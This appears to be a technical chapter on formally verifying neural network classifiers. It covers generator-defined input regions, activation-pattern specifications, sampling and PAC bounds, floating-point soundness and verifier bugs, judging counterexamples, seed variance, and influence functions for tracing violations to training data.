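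Images would require too many boxes for this approach to work, as the count for handwritten digits showed. Limits on single pixels also do not describe the conditions of use. Any pixel in a photograph of a road can be light or dark, so a box that contains all road scenes also contains all images of random noise.

Sensor data can cause a similar problem if other software processes it before it reaches the network. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied a system that detects faults in the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Domain experts helped them choose realistic disturbances to the raw measurements, such as noise, sensor drift and missing data. But the system's two neural networks receive histograms that earlier steps compute from those measurements. Each network has only ten hidden units, so Marabou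 always reaches a definite answer, but it cannot verify the whole algorithm. The proofs therefore cover ranges of histograms, and no proof connects those ranges to the disturbances the experts described.

### Describing realistic inputs with a second network

A generative model is a network that turns random numbers into realistic images. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed connecting the output of such a generator to the input of the classifier and verifying the two as one network. Let G_c be a generator for images of class c, and let z be the random numbers it receives. The classifier is globally robust in their sense if, for every class c and with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of z,

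for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖∞ ≤ ε, the network assigns the image G_c(z′) to class c.

Here ε limits the change in the random numbers, not in the pixels, so the perturbed image is another image from the generator, such as a slightly different handwritten 8. The property therefore covers natural variation but not an attacker who alters pixels independently, because the generator may never produce the altered image.

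Estimating the probability to within about one percentage point would require some 10,000 random draws and a local proof for each. In 2019, one proof took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so at a minute each the proofs would have taken about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta instead searched for counterexamples and found some in under a minute.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, make a second network part of the property itself. No one can define a stop sign in terms of pixel values, but a developer can train a detector for stop signs and then verify that the driving network brakes whenever the detector finds one. To restrict a property to realistic images, they use an autoencoder g, a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar inputs badly, so the verifier considers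 only images that satisfy

‖g(x) − x‖∞ ≤ ρ

where ρ is the largest reconstruction error the user allows. The verifier encodes both networks in one query, much as it does with the two copies in a global robustness query.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of adding an autoencoder to the query on a simpler property than robustness. Whenever a classifier chose a given digit, its score for that digit had to exceed the average of the others by roughly a set amount. When Marabou could search all possible images, none of the counterexamples looked like anything in the dataset, and many were random noise. With the autoencoder, the two counterexamples they show resemble digits. The classifier and autoencoder were tiny, each with one hidden layer of ten units, and the images were 14 by 14 pixels. Across all the properties they tested, all but one of the 2,200 verification tasks finished within 30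 minutes.

### VeriFlow and the most typical inputs

An autoencoder gives no probability that an image will occur. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, therefore use a flow model, a generator that can also run in reverse. For any image x, the reverse run recovers the random vector z that produces it, and the probability density of x follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det J(z)|

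The last term measures how much the flow stretches space around z. VeriFlow's layers keep it constant, so ranking images by density gives the same order as ranking their random vectors. The random vectors follow a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and falls as that sum grows. The most typical 1 per cent of images are therefore the ones that the flow produces from vectors with

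‖z‖₁ ≤ r

where r is the value that 1 per cent of random draws stay below. This condition is linear, and so is each piece of the flow, so an ordinary verifier can handle both.

The experiments used digits reduced to 10 by 10 pixels and a property like the one Xie and colleagues tested. Marabou's counterexamples were again noise when it could search every image, and recognisable sevens and eights when it searched only the most typical 1 per cent. Abu Zaid and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had suitably low confidence on atypical digits. Using the flow, they found odd-looking digits that the classifier recognised with high confidence, which would help a developer more than noise would.

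These experiments found violations. To obtain proofs, Abu Zaid and colleagues verified only part of the 1 per cent region, because the zonotope-based tool ERAN could not take the whole region as its starting set. As they enlarged that part, Marabou reached the 200-second time limit at a size where ERAN still completed the proof in 20 milliseconds.

The region also contains very atypical points. In a standard Laplace distribution with 100 coordinates, the sum of absolute values averages 100, and 1 per cent of draws have a sum below about 78. The region therefore includes a vector with one coordinate at 78 and the rest at zero, while the largest coordinate in an ordinary draw is only about 5. The flow never learned to turn such a vector into a digit. A random draw will almost never produce one, but a verifier does not favour likely points, and Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend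 to return the extreme ones. They reduced the problem by choosing a distribution that keeps the sum small, but they still consider calibrating such regions an open challenge.

### How far the guarantee depends on the generator

A proof of this kind depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator never produces a seven with a crossbar, the verifier never checks one. If it produces unreadable images, the classifier can "fail" on inputs that have no right answer. Using a network as a filter raises a similar concern. If a stop-sign detector misses faded signs, the property being verified doesn't cover them.

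Fijalkow and Gupta tested both concerns on digits. To check whether the images were readable, they showed 100 of them to five people, who identified 96 correctly. With such a small sample, the true share of unreadable images could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. To check whether the choice of generator mattered, they trained two generators on separate halves of a larger digit collection and used both to evaluate the same classifiers. The results were about the same, which suggests that chance differences in training matter little. But the two generators had the same design and learned from the same collection, so both probably miss whatever kinds of digits the collection lacks.

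Their other results show a much stronger dependence. The table gives the percentage of images that four classifiers labeled as the intended digit. One generator was trained on standard MNIST images, and the other was also trained on rotated, sheared and shifted copies.

| Classifier | Test set | Standard generator | Generator with altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard training | 99.8 | 98.9 | 92.8 |
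| Large, standard training | 99.8 | 99.4 | 93.8 |
| Large, trained on altered copies too | 99.8 | 99.3 | 97.7 |
| Trained to resist attacks | 99.6 | 98.9 | 93.2 |

The classifiers are nearly indistinguishable on the test set and with the standard generator. With the second generator, their accuracy falls by 1.6 to 6.1 points. These figures measure accuracy, but a robustness proof would depend on the generator's training data in the same way.

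Xie and colleagues recommend training the second network on different data from that used for the classifier, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to share a mistake. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply reference networks. Either step would make the description of realistic inputs more independent of the developer. Neither would prove that the description is complete, so a report of a robustness proof that relies on it should name the generator and its training data along with the radius.

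### Activation patterns

A developer can also define a region of inputs by the activation pattern they produce in the network, as Geng, Le and colleagues proposed in 2022. Geng, Wang and colleagues extend this idea in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024). A pattern marks each hidden ReLU as active, inactive or free. To build one for the digit 0, they run the network on the training images of that digit and fix the state of every unit that behaves the same way on at least 99 per cent of them. The verifier then tries to prove that the network classifies every input with this pattern as 0. Fixing the states reduces the number of cases the verifier has to check.

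A pattern that fixes many units excludes many real images of the digit 0. Geng and colleagues therefore free the units one at a time and keep each change only if the proof still succeeds. In a network with 1,024 hidden units, the first pattern for the digit 0 fixed 751 units and matched 71.5 per cent of the test images of that digit. After 751 calls to the verifier, the final pattern fixed 480 units and matched 98.8 per cent of the images. A faster version, which frees random groups of units together, needed 33 calls and produced a pattern that matched 93 per cent.

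Activation patterns also help verify the turning advisories of ACAS Xu, which the grid of boxes left unproved. For head-on encounters in which one network advises a weak left turn, boxes around three reference points covered 4.2 per cent of the region, while a pattern learned from the whole region and then reduced covered 32.4 per cent.

The guarantee needs no generator, and a user can check whether it applies to a new input by running the network once and comparing the pattern. It is weaker than robustness because a small perturbation can switch a fixed unit and take the input out of the pattern, where nothing is proved. Like robustness, it does not imply correctness. Geng and colleagues also accept patterns for which the proof succeeds only where the pattern overlaps a box around a reference input. The share of images matching such a pattern overstates what the proof covers.

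No verifier they tried could handle VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 hidden units in its fully connected layers alone, so they tested estimated patterns against two standard attacks, with 100 altered versions of each image per attack. None of the altered images that fooled the network matched the patterns. However, only about 40 per cent of the original training images matched them. Standard attacks also do not try to preserve the pattern, but an attacker who knew about the check could.

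### What sampling can guarantee

Random sampling avoids the need to prove anything about a whole region. Suppose a developer draws n inputs independently from the conditions of use and the network passes a test on all of them. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

The right-hand side equals 0.05 when pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. If the failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n samples would therefore be more than 95 per cent. So if there are no failures in the sample, the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand samples with no failures give a bound of 0.03 per cent, and a bound of one in a million requires three million such samples.

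The meaning of the bound depends on the test. If passing means the network classifies the input correctly, the bound concerns accuracy. If passing means local robustness at a given radius, each sample needs its own proof, and any input for which the verifier returns "unknown" must count as a failure. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network, so the method works for systems that no verifier can analyse as a whole.

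Like a certified score, the bound does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses or new conditions of use. At a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, about three inputs in every 10,000 fail, and an attacker who can search for them needs only one. For new conditions, suppose night scenes make up one in 100,000 inputs under the sampled conditions and the network fails on all of them. A sample of 10,000 will contain no night scenes about 90 per cent of the time, and the 0.03 per cent bound then holds for the sampled conditions. If the system later runs at night half the time, it will fail on half its inputs.

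### A PAC estimate of global robustness

Real networks produce failures, so a developer often has to estimate the failure rate instead of bounding it from a sample with no failures. A probably approximately correct (PAC) estimate lies within a chosen error η of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(2/δ)/(2η²) independent samples are enough. For an error of one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 18,400 samples. Bounding the rate at 1 per cent with the same confidence takes only 300 samples if none of them fail.

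In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply this framework to robustness. They draw the inputs from a probabilistic program, a generator that can include experts' knowledge of how realistic examples arise. Because they expect hardly any network to be robust around every input, they introduce a tolerance t. An input counts as robust if at most a fraction t of the random perturbations within the radius change its class. The result is the share of inputs that meet this condition.

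Small tolerances are hard to check by sampling perturbations directly, since measuring a fraction of class-changing perturbations as small as 10⁻¹⁰ would take billions of runs per input. Li and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which starts with 200 random perturbations, keeps the 10% that come closest to changing the class, generates new perturbations from those, and repeats. If the class first changes after ten rounds, the estimated fraction is about 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰.

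Splitting is too slow to use on every input, so their algorithm, ACE, applies it to a few dozen. It also makes a rough estimate for every input from 200 random perturbations, assuming that the margins follow a bell curve. It then fits a regression to the inputs that have both estimates and uses it to correct the rough estimates for the rest.

The test of ACE used a network that recognises handwritten characters from 50 classes, with an existing probabilistic program as the generator. The table shows the estimated percentage of robust characters at three tolerances, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions.

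| Method | Characters | Hours | t = 10⁻⁵ | t = 10⁻¹⁰ | t = 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 25 | 2.0 | 96.7 ± 4.5 | none | none |
| Splitting on every character | 70 | 2.0 | 94.9 ± 2.7 | 87.6 ± 3.5 | 76.4 ± 4.7 |
| ACE | 800 | 1.9 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 73.5 ± 2.8 |

In about the same time, ACE covers many more characters and gives steadier results. However, the small standard deviations do not rule out an error common to every repetition. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for the random choice of characters, but not for a poorly fitting bell curve or regression line. Li and colleagues found that both fitted well, and better at smaller radii.

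The fall from 95 to 73.5 per cent shows that about a fifth of the characters have perturbations that change their class but are so rare that random noise would hardly ever produce them. Gradient-based attacks search for such perturbations. Even the 73.5 per cent may include characters with adversarial examples, because the tolerance is above zero. Li and colleagues argue that a small tolerance is acceptable in systems that add random noise to their inputs as a defence. Without such a defence, their result measures robustness to random disturbances, and a developer concerned about attackers still needs a proof.

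## What a passed or failed verification says about the deployed network

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function of real numbers. The deployed network computes with floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so its scores differ slightly from those in the proof. A pass can be wrong because of this difference or because the verifier has a bug. A failure may come from the verifier's limits or a badly chosen property instead of a flaw in the network.

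### Why the order of additions matters

Double precision, the more accurate of the two most common floating-point formats, can store every whole number up to 2⁵³. It cannot store 2⁵³ + 1, which becomes 2⁵³ when the computer rounds down. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

Both lines add the same three numbers in a different order. Rounding to the nearest number, the usual default, gives the same two results.

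Every unit in a network computes a sum like this, often with hundreds of terms, and the software that runs the network determines the order in which they are added. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) compared five ways of computing a convolutional layer in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. The implementations usually produced different rounding errors, even after a single layer.

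Such errors are tiny, but they can make a proof false. Jia and Rinard adjusted the brightness of an image until a complete verifier could only just prove it robust. For each implementation they attacked, they then found inputs in the box around that image that the running network assigned to another class, although the verifier had certified that none existed.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

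Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two guarantees in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output the deployed network computes, in an environment that may vary from run to run.

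Interval arithmetic is sound in theory because it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If a verifier adds the three numbers above as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a network returns when it computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. If the verifier uses the network's order, it gets [0, 2], which contains both results. The bounds are therefore guaranteed to hold for the deployed network only if the verifier uses the same order or allows for every order. Checking each order separately is impractical, because there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and a unit that takes a 784-pixel image as input adds 784.

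Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness. They designed networks to mislead verifiers, and succeeded with every verifier they tested.

### Allowing for rounding errors

A single bound can also cover the rounding error for every order of addition, but it gives a wider range. In double precision, rounding to the nearest number changes a result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻⁵³ of its size. A sum of n numbers is therefore wrong by at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For the three numbers above, this is about 4, so the result lies between −3 and 5.

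Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds a bound of this kind to Lipschitz certificates. The ordinary check compares the margin m(x) with Kr, where K is the Lipschitz constant and r the Euclidean radius. The new check requires

m(x) > Kr + E₁ + E₂

where m(x) is the margin that the deployed network computes, E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ is the largest at any input within r of x. The proof goes from the computed margin at x to the exact one, then to the exact margin at the perturbed input, and finally to the computed margin there. It needs this detour because rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant of its own. To find the errors, the method works forward through the layers. At each one, it multiplies the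 error so far by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds the layer's own rounding error.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified in single precision, the format these networks run in. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
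|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the larger loss there to the inputs. CIFAR-10 images are much larger vectors relative to the radius, and larger numbers produce larger rounding errors. The network's size does not explain the difference, because the 62-character network has the same architecture and loses only about one point.

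The lost certificates were not necessarily false. In ordinary MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Murray found counterexamples from rounding errors, but only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. At the standard radii, an attack found none for any certified test image. After Murray altered the weights to magnify the rounding errors, the MNIST network kept almost all its accuracy, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, as were 2.5 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST certificates and 7.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 ones. Rounding therefore deserves most attention when a developer verifies a network that someone else supplied.

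The new check certified nothing on the altered networks. It also certifies nothing for networks that run in 16-bit floating point, where the error bounds become too large.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight program verifiers on 912 tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and reported 121 violations that did not exist.

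### Fixed-point arithmetic

A developer can avoid the problem of order by having the network use fixed-point arithmetic. Every number is then a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, so the computer adds integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no result exceeds the available range. A 64-bit integer can store 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, so the sum in the earlier example is always 1.

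Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which store their weights and intermediate values as low-precision integers. A verifier can model their arithmetic exactly, but it has to include every rounding step, because multiplying two fixed-point numbers produces extra digits that the program must eventually discard. If the program adds up all the products before it rounds, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result.

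Quantising changes the weights, so the quantised network computes a different function from the original. A proof for the floating-point version does not carry over, so the developer has to verify the quantised version.

### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier based on a correct theory can still have incorrect code. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the 2023 verification competition. Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a vision-transformer set, and no competitor found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

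Zhou and colleagues built test problems with known counterexamples, so any tool that claims to prove robustness on one of them is wrong. For each chosen input, they picked a point near the edge of the box of allowed perturbations around it, then trained the network to misclassify that point while resisting attacks elsewhere in the box. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 across 26 small networks.

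α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all claimed such proofs. The first two failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both tools "proved" all nine boxes when they split on the states of units. Both relied on the same library to compute bounds, and the library wrongly assumed that the windows always lie side by side without overlapping. A developer who checked one tool against the other on that network would have found no disagreement. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

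The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported proofs for all ten boxes on a network with a smooth activation function and for 19 of 20 boxes on two vision transformers. Its developers suspect the way it interacts with an external solver but do not know the exact cause.

The 2024 version of Marabou and a fourth tool, PyRAT, did not report any false property as proved. This is limited evidence that they are sound, because the networks have at most 75 inputs and both tools left most of the boxes undecided within the 100-second limit. Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, which gives stronger evidence, but Zhou and colleagues note that this technique works only with the verifier it was written for.

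### Checking a failure

A failed verification also needs checking before anyone looks for its cause. If the verifier returns a counterexample, the developer should run the deployed network on it, using the same hardware, software and number format as in normal use. For a global property, the counterexample is a pair of inputs, and the developer should run both. The developer should also check that the system could receive the input. A verifier may return a pixel brightness of 0.5013, but an ordinary image file stores only multiples of 1/255. Rounding the pixels can remove the violation or move the image outside the permitted radius.

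If the network does not violate the property when run on the counterexample, the counterexample is spurious. Further splitting may remove it, and it gives no reason to suspect the training data.

A timeout is even less informative, because the property may be true or false. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on several MNIST classifiers. For a six-layer network at radius 0.05, it produced 102 proofs, 507 counterexamples and 231 timeouts, so the network was robust on between 12 and 40 per cent of those images. For a two-layer network at the same radius, only 16 of 993 runs timed out, so the range was 10 to 11 per cent. The number of proofs alone is therefore little help in judging which network was more robust.

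### Violations that an expert would accept

A real counterexample is not always an error. Suppose a slight change to a handwritten 0 closes a loop and makes it look like a 6. A network that changes its answer to 6 violates local robustness, but a person might also read the changed digit as a 6.

Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample a false positive if the network's label for the altered image is one that an oracle would accept. The oracle stands for a domain expert and gives each image one or more acceptable labels. Experts cannot label thousands of images, so the group used other classifiers instead. A label counted as acceptable if at least three of nine classifiers predicted it for MNIST, or at least four of thirteen for CIFAR-10.

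On the two-layer MNIST network at radius 0.03, the classifiers marked 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives. When the group checked all 695 by eye, they found that 13 of the 48 were marked wrongly and that the classifiers had missed another 44. The correct total was therefore 79 false positives, or 11.4 per cent. The paper gives 12.86 per cent, which does not match its own counts. The same check on one CIFAR-10 network found 35 false positives among 615 counterexamples, or 5.7 per cent. The classifiers missed more than half of the false positives on both datasets, so they are a poor replacement for an expert when a developer needs to judge a particular counterexample.

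The set of labels that the classifiers accepted for each image was more useful for guiding the search. Afzal and colleagues changed the query so that a counterexample had to receive a label outside that set. On the MNIST network, the verifier still found a counterexample for 682 images, only 13 fewer than before. The group judged 660 of these to be real errors, so the share of false positives fell to 3.2 per cent. In most cases where the original query had returned an excusable counterexample, the same box also contained a real error, so the network was not robust there.

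An expert's judgement matters even more for a global property, because the pair of conflicting answers does not show which of them is wrong, if either is.

### How much depends on the random seed

A confirmed error may have little to do with the training data, because the trained network also depends on the seed, a number that determines the random initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, by Minh Le and Phuong Cao, measures how much the seed alone affects certification.

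They trained ten small residual networks on MNIST with the same data and settings but different seeds, and stopped each one when it reached 99.4 per cent accuracy on the test set. They did the same for the task of detecting frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, stopping at 84 per cent. They then ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table shows some of the results, with standard deviations across the ten seeds.

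| Dataset | Spread in accuracy | Radius | Average share certified | Spread in share certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 points | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.06 points | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.06 points | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.2 points | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.2 points | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The certified shares of the best and worst MNIST networks differed by as much as 83 points, even though the networks were almost equally accurate. This is partly because, at these radii, the certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 increase in radius. Two networks whose certifiable radii differ by only 0.001 can therefore score 30 points apart at the same fixed radius.

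Le and Cao also compared each network's score on the first 50 images with its score on the other 50. For MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius, so the differences in score came from the networks rather than the choice of images. For the Mars photographs, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Most of the spreads were about 5 or 6 points, close to the sampling error of about 5 points for a share measured on 100 images, so the evidence that the seed affects the score is weaker.

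The study counts only proofs, so a timeout lowers the score as much as a counterexample does. Some of the variation may therefore come from how easy each network is to verify. Le and Cao note that their largest spreads exceed the improvements of 2 to 10 points reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. But the networks in the study had no robustness training, and networks trained to be certifiable may vary less between seeds, so the comparison doesn't show that those improvements are due to chance.

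### Separating the data from other causes

A developer can test whether the data caused a failure by keeping the data fixed and changing one other possible cause at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Ask experts to label the counterexample without seeing the network's answer | They accept the network's answer |
| Arithmetic | Run the same weights on the counterexample at higher precision | The violation disappears |
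| Random seed | Retrain with other seeds and verify the same property | The violation appears in only some of the networks |
| Architecture | Train other designs, each with several seeds | The violation appears in only one design |
| Training method | Retrain the same design with a method that rewards robustness | The violation disappears |

The tests for the specification and the arithmetic come first because they need no retraining. A developer can also test a global specification against the data. If two correctly labelled examples of different classes lie within ε of each other, the property is too strict, because it requires the same answer for both and no accurate classifier can give it. A margin or confidence threshold may exempt these inputs, but an accurate network can then pass only if it has low confidence on at least one of them.

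In the tests that involve retraining, the developer has to run the verifier again near the original input, not just try the old counterexample, because the new network may fail at a different point in the same box. If a violation recurs in all of ten retrained networks, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would recur in at least 74 per cent of further ones, a much stronger conclusion than the developer could draw from two or three networks.

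The training method alone can greatly change a network's Lipschitz bound. The GloRo network for CIFAR-10 had a far smaller bound than the ordinary one, although both were trained on the same images. A developer would have been wrong to blame those images for the ordinary network's steepness.

A violation that survives all these tests probably comes from the data, but the developer can check by changing the data and keeping everything else the same. Attribution methods can suggest which examples to remove or correct. The developer needs to train networks from several seeds on each version of the data, because a single retrained network might pass by luck. If all ten networks trained on the original data fail and only five of ten fail after the change, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. If seven fail after the change, the figure is about 21 per cent,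 and the developer needs more runs.

The causes can also act together. If the training set contains no examples from some region, the seed may decide the network's answer there. A violation in that region then appears in some networks and not in others, which makes the seed look like the only cause, even though adding examples from the region could remove the violation from all of them. A developer who finds a violation that depends on the seed should check how many training examples lie near it before ruling out the data.

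## Tracing a counterexample to training examples

After confirming that a violation is real and probably comes from the data, a developer looks for the training examples that caused it. This means asking whether the network would still violate the property if it had been trained without those examples. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) treats answering such counterfactual questions as predicting a function that takes a subset of the training set and returns a measure of how a network trained on that subset behaves. For a counterexample, a natural measure is the network's margin at that input.

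Retraining gives the most direct answer but is often too slow. With 50,000 training examples, leaving out each one in turn takes 50,000 training runs, and there are about 10⁴⁰ possible groups of ten. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the answer from the existing network.

### Deriving the influence function

The best-known estimate is the influence function, which statisticians developed for small models in the 1970s and 1980s. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. Training chooses the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n examples,

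R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Instead of deleting an example z outright, suppose we reduce its weight in this average by a small amount t. The new weights θₜ minimise R(θ) − t·L(z, θ), and the gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇R(θₜ) − t∇L(z, θₜ) = 0

The gradient of R was also zero at the original weights θ. For a small change, ∇R(θₜ) is therefore about H(θₜ − θ), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Using ∇L(z, θ) in place of ∇L(z, θₜ) adds an error of order t² only, which leaves

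θₜ − θ ≈ t·H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to t = 1/n. The gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less.

The last step is to convert a change in weights into a change in margin. Let c be the class that the property requires at the counterexample x*, and let M(x*, θ) be the score of c minus the highest other score, which is negative because x* is a counterexample. Removing z changes it by about

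(1/n) ∇M(x*, θ) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

If this number is positive, the example contributed to the violation. If it is larger than the size of the negative margin, x* would no longer be a counterexample, according to the estimate.

### An example small enough to check

Suppose a developer fits f(x) = θx by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, −2). The first two lie on y = x, and (1, −2) looks like a labelling error. The fit gives θ = Σxy / Σx² = 3/6 = 0.5. The property requires f(1) > 0.75, and the model violates it because f(1) = 0.5.

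With the loss ½(y − θx)², the Hessian is the average of x², which is 2, and the gradient for one point is −x(y − θx), which is 2.5 for (1, −2). Removing that point should raise θ by 2.5/(3 × 2) = 0.417 and f(1) to 0.917. Retraining on the other two points gives f(1) = 1, so the estimate is slightly low but correctly predicts that the violation disappears.

| Removed point | Predicted f(1) | f(1) after retraining | Leverage |
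|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.417 | 0.4 | 1/6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.167 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
| (1, −2) | 0.917 | 1 | 1/6 |

The estimate for (2, 2) is much too small because the formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, but removing a point also removes its contribution to that curvature. Statisticians call a point's share of the curvature its leverage. In least squares, the true change equals the estimate divided by one minus the leverage, which for (2, 2) is three times the estimate.

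One example among thousands seldom has this much leverage, but an unusual example or a group of examples can. The influence estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. The estimate for removing both (2, 2) and (1, −2) is f(1) = 0.583, which still violates the property, but retraining on (1, 1) alone gives f(1) = 1, which satisfies it.

### Applying the estimate to a neural network

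Neural networks violate the assumptions of the derivation. Their loss has many minima, training often stops before reaching one, and a ReLU has no derivative at zero. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative eigenvalues, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions. A common remedy, called damping, adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also describes the Gauss-Newton approximation, which replaces the Hessian with a matrix that has no negative eigenvalues.

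Damping makes the inverse stable but changes the size of the estimates. With λ = 2 in the example above, every predicted change halves. Removing (1, −2) then gives a prediction of 0.708, so the violation wrongly appears to remain. The ranking of the three points stays the same. A developer should therefore use the scores to decide which examples to investigate, not to predict whether a violation will disappear.

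The Hessian of a network with a million weights has 10¹² entries, too many to invert directly. Koh and Liang compute the product H⁻¹∇M(x*, θ) by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as long as computing a gradient. They then multiply this product by the gradient of each training example. The product is computed only once for each new counterexample, but computing the gradients of all the training examples requires a pass over the data. *Traceprop* (2026) saves compressed gradients during training to avoid this pass. According to the paper, preparing for attribution after training takes one or two extra passes, which often require more computation than fine-tuning the model.

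Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a convolutional network with 2,616 weights, trained on a tenth of MNIST. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss on a misclassified image had a correlation of 0.86. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and continuing training from the existing weights, so the result is encouraging but doesn't test full retraining. The network used a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs. In a separate test on a linear classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, like a ReLU, the estimates were much too large. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve when computing influence raised the correlation to 0.95.

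Their hospital experiment is closer to tracing a failure. They removed 20 of the 24 children from a dataset of diabetic patients, so that three of the remaining four were readmitted, and trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 patients to predict readmission. The model misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients did not expose the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

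### Why a robustness failure is harder to attribute

A misclassified patient is a fixed input, whereas robustness depends on the worst input in a whole box. Write W(θ) for the worst-case margin, the smallest value of M(x′, θ) over all x′ in the box. For the weights θ′ after retraining,

W(θ′) ≤ M(x*, θ′)

A negative margin at the old counterexample x* proves that the property still fails, but if the margin is positive, the property may still fail at another input.

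Suppose the margin is 0.1 + θu, where u is a perturbation between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.3, the worst perturbation is u = −1, which gives a margin of −0.2. If removing some training examples changes θ to −0.3, the margin at u = −1 rises to 0.4, but the margin at u = 1 falls to −0.2. The network is no more robust than before, although an attribution at the old counterexample would show a large improvement.

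### When the gradient at the worst input is enough

For small changes in the weights, a result called Danskin's theorem shows when a developer can ignore this movement. It requires a closed and bounded set of inputs, such as a box, and a margin whose gradient with respect to the weights is continuous. Suppose also that x* is the only worst input, and let d be a small change in the weights. The new worst-case margin cannot exceed the new margin at x*, so

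W(θ + d) ≤ M(x*, θ + d) ≈ W(θ) + d·∇M(x*, θ)

For a lower limit, let x_d be the worst input after the change. Its margin before the change was at least W(θ), so, up to a similarly small error,

W(θ + d) ≥ W(θ) + d·∇M(x_d, θ)

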